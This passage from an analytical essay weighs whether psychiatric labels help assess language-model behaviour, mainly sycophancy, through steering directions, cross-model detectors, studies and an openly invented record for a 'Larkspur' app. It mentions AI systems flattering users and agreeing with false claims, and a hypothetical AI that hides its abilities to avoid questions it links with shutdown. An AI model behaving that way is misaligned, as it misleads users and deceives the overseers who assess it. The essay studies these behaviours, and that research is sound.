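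Some directions do last a long time. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions at 17 points during the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and early ones could still change the finished assistant's behaviour. But the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, an angle of more than 70 degrees. A direction can therefore still change a model's behaviour as intended after it has stopped measuring the trait accurately.

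These directions appear early, which also means that finding one in a model cannot establish a diagnosis the way finding the extra chromosome does. OLMo had a direction for evil long before it could hold a conversation, and any model that can play a sycophantic character will probably have one for sycophancy. A diagnosis would have to depend on how high the model's usual level is, as it does with blood pressure, which everyone has. Comparing levels between versions requires a common scale.

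Findings about one model tend to carry over better to another when the two share an ancestor. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes a direction that researchers could not extract from one model with the standard method but recovered from a related fine-tuned variant. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), trait directions worked more reliably on text from the model they came from than on another model's text. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026), the way personas changed one model's answers generally predicted the changes in another's only moderately well. The exception was the prediction from Tülu to Llama 3.1, which are assistants trained from the same pretrained model. It explained about 70% of the variation.

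The lists of numbers from unrelated models differ in length, so researchers need a way to translate between them. In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) gave every model the same 300 reference texts and described each direction by its similarity to the model's activity on those texts. For ten directions, including sycophancy, toxicity and refusal, the descriptions had an average similarity of 0.79 between Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models, but only 0.19 between these four and Gemma.

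The 0.79 somewhat overstates the similarity, because Kim and Han chose the layer in each model where it was highest. But the directions also worked in models that weren't used to find them. Detectors built from the other families recognised 94% to 100% of sycophancy examples in Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but only 5% in Gemma. Adding a translated refusal direction raised one model's refusal rate by up to 46 percentage points. However, the detectors classified the prompts a model read, which is easier than measuring how sycophantic the model itself is.

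In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) come closer to that, because some of their detectors judged what the model itself wrote. They also used reference texts, but combined all of a model's layers instead of choosing one. On average, detectors kept at least 85% of their above-chance performance when moved to another model, but some lost more. For unsafe replies on one set of prompts, the AUC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 even with the best available source model, keeping about 81% of the above-chance performance. For identifying the true answer on a test of common misconceptions, it fell from 0.891 to 0.725, keeping only 58%. Some transfers failed even though a detector trained on the new model could easily find the property. A negative result from a detector trained on another model is therefore weak evidence that a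 model is free of the condition.

After retraining, an assessor with access to the weights should extract the direction again, check that adding and removing it still changes the behaviour, and set a new cut-off using replies that people have independently judged for sycophancy. Because the cut-off depends on these judgements of behaviour, an internal measure can't replace behavioural tests, but it can show where to look for a symptom that the usual prompts no longer bring out.

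The dispute over Claude Opus 4.7 depends partly on whether its emotion scores are on the same scale as Mythos Preview's. Critics compare the two models' internal patterns for emotion, and the comparison is valid only if the scales match. Outsiders can't check this without the weights, but Anthropic could by having both models read the same emotional texts and comparing their scores.

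## Deciding whether the label is worth using

Suppose an assessor finds that one version of a chatbot agrees with false claims in 30% of long conversations. The assessor could report that figure or diagnose the chatbot as sycophantic. The figure is more exact and easier to check, so the diagnosis is worth adding only if it helps someone predict behaviour that nobody has measured yet, or helps a developer decide whether to change the system prompt or retrain the model.

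A label based only on how often a model agrees carries less information than the percentage itself. With a cut-off of 20%, a model that agrees 21% of the time gets the same diagnosis as one that agrees 80% of the time, and a different diagnosis from one at 19%. Any advantage of using the label has to come from what people know about other cases. A doctor who diagnoses Down's syndrome knows to check the heart, because other doctors have examined thousands of patients with the extra chromosome. Nobody has collected comparable knowledge about sycophantic models.

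### Whether a diagnosis predicts anything new

No published study seems to compare diagnoses of AI models with plain rates. Watson and Hessami acknowledge in *Psychopathia Machinalis* that the usefulness of their categories still needs extensive testing.

Psychiatrists have made this comparison for people. *Context v. algorithm* (van Os, Pries and colleagues, 2023) used a survey of 6,646 Dutch adults, each interviewed up to four times between 2007 and 2018, to predict who would start to need care, use mental health services or take medication. Thirteen DSM diagnoses predicted these outcomes when considered alone. They added nothing once the researchers included simple counts of symptoms, whether a disorder was new or persistent, and facts about the person's history and circumstances. However, the researchers had used DSM diagnoses to decide who had a new or persistent disorder. The result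 therefore means that the specific disorder mattered little once one knew how many symptoms people had and how long they had been ill.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, came closest to such a test with language models. They asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards a specific task, then gave them the task, either in the same conversation or in a new one. They repeated this under 54 combinations of settings and instructions. The table gives average correlations across those combinations within each model.

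| Behaviour | Statement and behaviour, same conversation | Statement and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one set-up and in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Even in the same conversation, broad personality scores had correlations of at most about 0.07 with honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking. Narrow questions about one task predicted behaviour much better, which is discouraging for broad diagnoses. But a model's statements about sycophancy stopped predicting its behaviour once they were no longer in its context. For implicit bias, the link was stable but reversed, so a model gave more stereotyped answers under the settings where it expressed a stronger intention to avoid them.

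The correlation of −0.02 for sycophancy means that knowing the settings in which a model gave in most in one set-up doesn't help predict where it would give in most in the other. The model's overall rate could still be stable. If it gave in to 40% of users in both set-ups, the correlation could still be zero, but a diagnosis based on its average would be correct.

Test scores can also mislead. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* found that the models that behaved worst in realistic tasks involving sexism and racism tended to score lowest on tests of those attitudes.

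*Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a more favourable result. A model fine-tuned on the choices a depressed person might make also became more likely to pick depressive answers on a clinical questionnaire that was not part of the fine-tuning. The label "depressed" predicted something new, but textbooks already link those choices to those symptoms, and the model had probably learned the link in pretraining. Predicting a behaviour that no textbook connects with depression would be a harder test.

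The best argument for a label is that one underlying state may cause many failures. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) draws this conclusion from emergent misalignment and recommends analysing such states instead of individual prompts. Sycophancy may not be a single state, though. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared agreement with a user's false claims, agreement with true ones, and praise for the user. They used sums and simple facts that the models got right when asked neutrally. The models' internal directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in early layers (cosine similarity 0.99) but nearly unrelated by layer 25 (0.07). The direction for praise had little in common with either. Adding or subtracting one direction mainly changed the corresponding behaviour.

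A developer who stops a model from agreeing falsely may therefore leave its flattery unchanged. But behaviours with separate directions can still increase together, as when the April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts. Researchers would have to measure both behaviours in many model versions to find out how well one predicts the other.

A fair test of the label could use about 60 versions from different developers. One team would measure how often each version agrees with false claims. Another would diagnose each version from the same transcripts, using a published manual. Researchers would then measure something neither team had looked at, such as how often each version praises a bad poem, and fit the equation

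praise rate = a + b × agreement rate + c × diagnosis + error

where the diagnosis is 1 for versions with the label and 0 for the others. The diagnosis is useful if including it makes the predictions more accurate for versions left out of the fitting. Researchers should leave out whole families of models at a time, because predicting the behaviour of a close relative is too easy. The diagnosis might help if the second team noticed something in the transcripts that the rate misses, or if sycophantic models really are a separate group with few cases in between.

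### Whether a diagnosis helps to choose a remedy

Jeong wants diagnosis to decide between "Shell Therapy", which changes a model's instructions or surroundings, and "Core Therapy", which changes its weights. If the cause is in the weights, Jeong thinks new instructions can at best relieve the symptoms. That may be right, but relieving the symptoms can be a sensible choice. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports child-safety issues that it had largely dealt with by updating the Claude app's system prompt while it worked on training changes for future models. Anthropic could make that decision without naming a disorder, as long as it knew the new prompt worked.

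A remedy that seems to follow from a diagnosis can also fail. The psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui measures what he calls collective pathology in groups of AI agents. In *Whose Psychiatry Was Summoned?* (2026), he describes trying to reduce it by instructing agents to treat one another as individuals. The pathology did not decrease, and the agents given the instruction became its main source. In another of his experiments, with 602 runs on four models, the bare instruction "Act ethically" produced more of what he calls dissociation than instructions that gave reasons. Fukui's team devised these measures, so other groups need to repeat the work, but the results are a good reason to test a remedy before relying on it.

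Even in psychiatry, the diagnosis may not decide the treatment. *Influences on prescribing in borderline personality disorder* cites a 2017 study in which outpatients' symptoms predicted their prescriptions better than their DSM diagnoses did. This is evidence about how doctors prescribe, not about which drugs work.

To test whether a diagnosis helps engineers choose a remedy, researchers could make chatbots sycophantic on purpose, half through the system prompt and half through fine-tuning. Engineers who didn't know the cause would choose a remedy, and the researchers would check on new prompts whether it worked. All the engineers would see the same test results, but only half would also see a diagnosis, so that a benefit from the test results wouldn't be mistaken for a benefit from the diagnosis. If engineers without a diagnosis chose correctly 60% of the time, the experiment would need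 about 80 decisions in each group to have a good chance of detecting an improvement to 80%.

### Rates, profiles and incident reports

The simplest alternative to a diagnosis is to report how often a named version of a model shows each behaviour. Developers already publish such rates. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that hallucination and sycophancy had improved markedly since Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. A reader who saw only "no longer sycophantic" would miss the caveat. But each rate covers only the prompts used to measure it, and a long list of rates doesn't show which behaviours belong together or share a cause.

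A graded profile groups the rates without drawing a line between sick and healthy. Psychiatry's main example is the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology, or HiTOP. Its developers worked out which symptoms tend to occur together and arranged more than 100 narrow dimensions, such as insomnia and suspiciousness, under six broad spectra. *Do We Need a Novel Framework for Classifying Psychopathology?* reports that HiTOP dimensions have predicted impairment, treatment-seeking and suicidality better than traditional diagnoses.

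Profiles seem to suit language models well. The label "emergently misaligned" doesn't capture the differences that Wang and colleagues found between copies of GPT-4o trained on different bad data. The features active inside each copy partly predicted these differences. For sycophancy, a profile might give separate scores for false agreement, praise and giving up a correct answer under pressure. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) instead tries to describe sycophancy as a combination of human personality traits. In early results from small models, the direction for sycophancy was most similar to the one for extraversion, but this similarity alone doesn't show that extraversion contributes to sycophancy.

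People who use a profile still have to make yes-or-no decisions. McGorry, Hickie and colleagues (2025), in *New diagnosis in psychiatry*, recommend setting thresholds on the scale, which can differ between decisions and change with new evidence. A company could tolerate more agreement with doubtful claims in a brainstorming app than in a medical one. McGorry and colleagues also point out that HiTOP rests mainly on data from single occasions and doesn't yet capture the course of an illness. That is a serious gap for models, whose behaviour can change with the next update. Copying HiTOP's method would also require a large sample of models, and deciding which to include raises the same difficulty as it does for questionnaires.

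Engineers have a third option, the incident report, which records what went wrong, who was affected, what caused it and how the company repaired it. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update was essentially an incident report, and it made clear that the company had changed a product and then reversed the change. But an incident report depends on the company's willingness to publish, and it usually begins with a sudden change that somebody notices, so a chatbot that has flattered users since its release might never prompt one.

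A developer can use rates, profiles and incident reports together, since a profile consists of rates and an incident report can include them. To be worth using, a psychiatric category would have to improve on that combination.

### Objections to the vocabulary, and the replies

Many critics object to psychiatric words because they suggest an inner life. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that mental vocabulary can lead users to take a model's text as evidence that the model perceives, believes or understands. Researchers use such language too, and according to the review, Ibrahim and Cheng found that it is becoming more common in the abstracts of computer-science papers.

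Watson and Hessami reply that their framework is "analogical, not literal". They think the analogy makes strange behaviour easier to understand, gives different professions a shared vocabulary and helps people anticipate new failures. They illustrate this with an AI that wrongly connects harmless questions with being shut down, starts avoiding them, hides its ability to answer them and finally justifies the deception to itself. The sequence is plausible, but they present no system that went through it. If researchers found the stages occurring in that order more often than in others, that would show the analogy can help people anticipate failures.

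A disclaimer in a paper also does little for people who encounter only the label, such as Watson and Hessami's "Existential Anxiety". More careful wording helps. *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023) defends clinical metaphors provided they are precise, and uses chatbot "hallucinations" as its example. A hallucination is a false perception, whereas confabulation means giving a false account without intending to deceive. "Confabulation" can therefore describe an invented court case without implying that the chatbot perceived anything.

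Replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation" does not answer the objection that these words stigmatise patients, because confabulation is also a symptom, mostly of memory disorders. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, write as psychiatrists who worry about people who hallucinate, and they propose "AI misinformation" instead. Au Yeung and colleagues raise a similar concern about "AI psychosis", and about the wider habit of using the language of severe mental illness for anything that goes wrong with AI. "Misinformation" avoids the problem but is less exact, since it also covers a chatbot that accurately repeats a false newspaper story. "Invented facts" would be clearer than "hallucination", "confabulation" or "misinformation".

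A diagnosis may also shift responsibility from the developer to the machine. According to the review of anthropomorphism, Petersen and Almor found that describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument affects how people divide the blame for harm between the system and its creators. The sentence "GPT-4o developed a sycophancy disorder" doesn't mention OpenAI, which trained, tested and released the update. A separate experiment would be needed to test whether diagnostic wording has this effect on readers. Jeong's format offers some protection by requiring every report to name the provider and describe the instructions.

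Jeong's main argument is more about the case report than the vocabulary. People described GPT-4o's behaviour as sycophancy, an alignment failure, reward hacking or over-optimisation, and had no common format for comparing it with other cases. Jeong argues that medicine solved this problem with standard reports, and that doctors first recognised AIDS through a cluster of them. That example supports standard records more than labels. The first reports, in 1981, described unusual infections in previously healthy young men, a year before the disease was named AIDS.

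Anthropic said it hired a psychiatrist because Claude has many human-like tendencies, so methods developed for assessing people might reveal something about its character. That justifies trying the method, which should then be judged by its predictions. An assessor could test Anthropic's prediction that the model is mildly rigid with different users by giving it the same request from very different people. The prediction that it will suppress distress is much harder to test, because a model with no distress would look the same.

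Fukui accepts that psychiatric concepts can be useful without implying human processes, but he points out that Anthropic used only one school of psychiatry. He redescribes the psychiatrist's findings in the terms of three others. In DSM terms, for example, the "compulsion to perform" becomes perfectionism with a sensitivity to rejection, and in cognitive therapy terms it becomes a belief that one's worth depends on competence. These descriptions lead to different next steps, such as measuring a trait or challenging a belief. Fukui wrote all the alternatives himself from the published summary, so they don't show how other clinicians would assess the model.

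His more serious point is that the psychiatrist had none of the outside evidence clinicians use to check what a patient tells them. Anthropic could supply substitutes, including training records, logs of ordinary use and fresh copies of the model. These would make a psychiatric assessment easier to defend, though much of the evidence would then be the same rates an engineer would report.

### A record for a defensible diagnosis

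Other people need enough detail to check a finding and to know when it is out of date, whatever terms the assessor uses. The example below is invented, including the Larkspur app and all the results.

| Entry | Invented finding |
|---|---|
| Object of diagnosis | The Larkspur app with memory off, including its weights, system prompt and filters |
| Version and date | Version 4.1, tested from 9 to 13 November 2026 |
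| Prompts | 400 false claims about health, money and history |
| Users | 20 simulated users, all friendly and all writing in English |
| Conversation length | Each claim made once as an opening message and once after 40 turns |
| Measure | Replies that accept the claim: 32 of 400 (8%) as an opening message, 120 of 400 (30%) after 40 friendly turns, 36 of 400 (9%) after neutral text of the same length |
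| Agreement between raters | Two people labelled 100 replies separately and agreed on 92; kappa 0.81 |
| Fresh start | The 120 accepted claims repeated in new chats: 11 accepted (9%) |
| Remedy tried | An instruction to check claims, added to the system prompt: 44 of 400 accepted (11%) after 40 friendly turns |
| Internal evidence | None collected |
| Expiry | Any change to the weights, system prompt or filters, and in any case 13 February 2027 |

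What is being diagnosed, here an app, determines which event makes the record expire. The record also expires on a fixed date, in case the company changes the app without announcing it. Until then, the assessor could rerun 50 of the long conversations each week and repeat the full test if fewer than 8 or more than 22 end in agreement. If nothing has changed, each check would have about a 2% chance of raising a false alarm. If the agreement rate fell from 30% to 10%, a check would detect it about 88% of the time, but it would detect a fall to 20% only about 19% of the time.

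When the record expires, repeating the old measurement may miss a problem that has taken a new form. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a broader check. Software gives the old and new versions of a model the same varied prompts, generates hypotheses about how their answers differ, and tests those hypotheses blind on prompts it has not used before. This could reveal that the new version accepts fewer false claims but now disputes true ones.

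Using the invented record, an assessor could write: "In November 2026, the Larkspur app with memory off accepted about 30% of false claims after 40 turns with friendly simulated users, compared with 8% in opening messages." If the conversations are independent, the margin of error on the 30% is four to five percentage points. The assessor could add that friendly conversation, and not length alone, made the app more likely to agree. One extra instruction removed most of the increase, so a developer could act on the report the same day.

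The assessor could not write "Larkspur 4.1 is sycophantic", because nobody tested the weights under a range of system prompts or measured praise, and the app rejected 92% of false claims in opening messages. "The system prompt causes the problem" would also be unsupported, because an instruction can control a tendency that comes from the weights. The test also doesn't show that Larkspur misleads 30% of its users, because every test conversation contained a false claim and most real ones may not. If one long conversation in 50 contained a false claim, and the app responded as it had in the test, it would accept a false claim in about 0.6% of long conversations.
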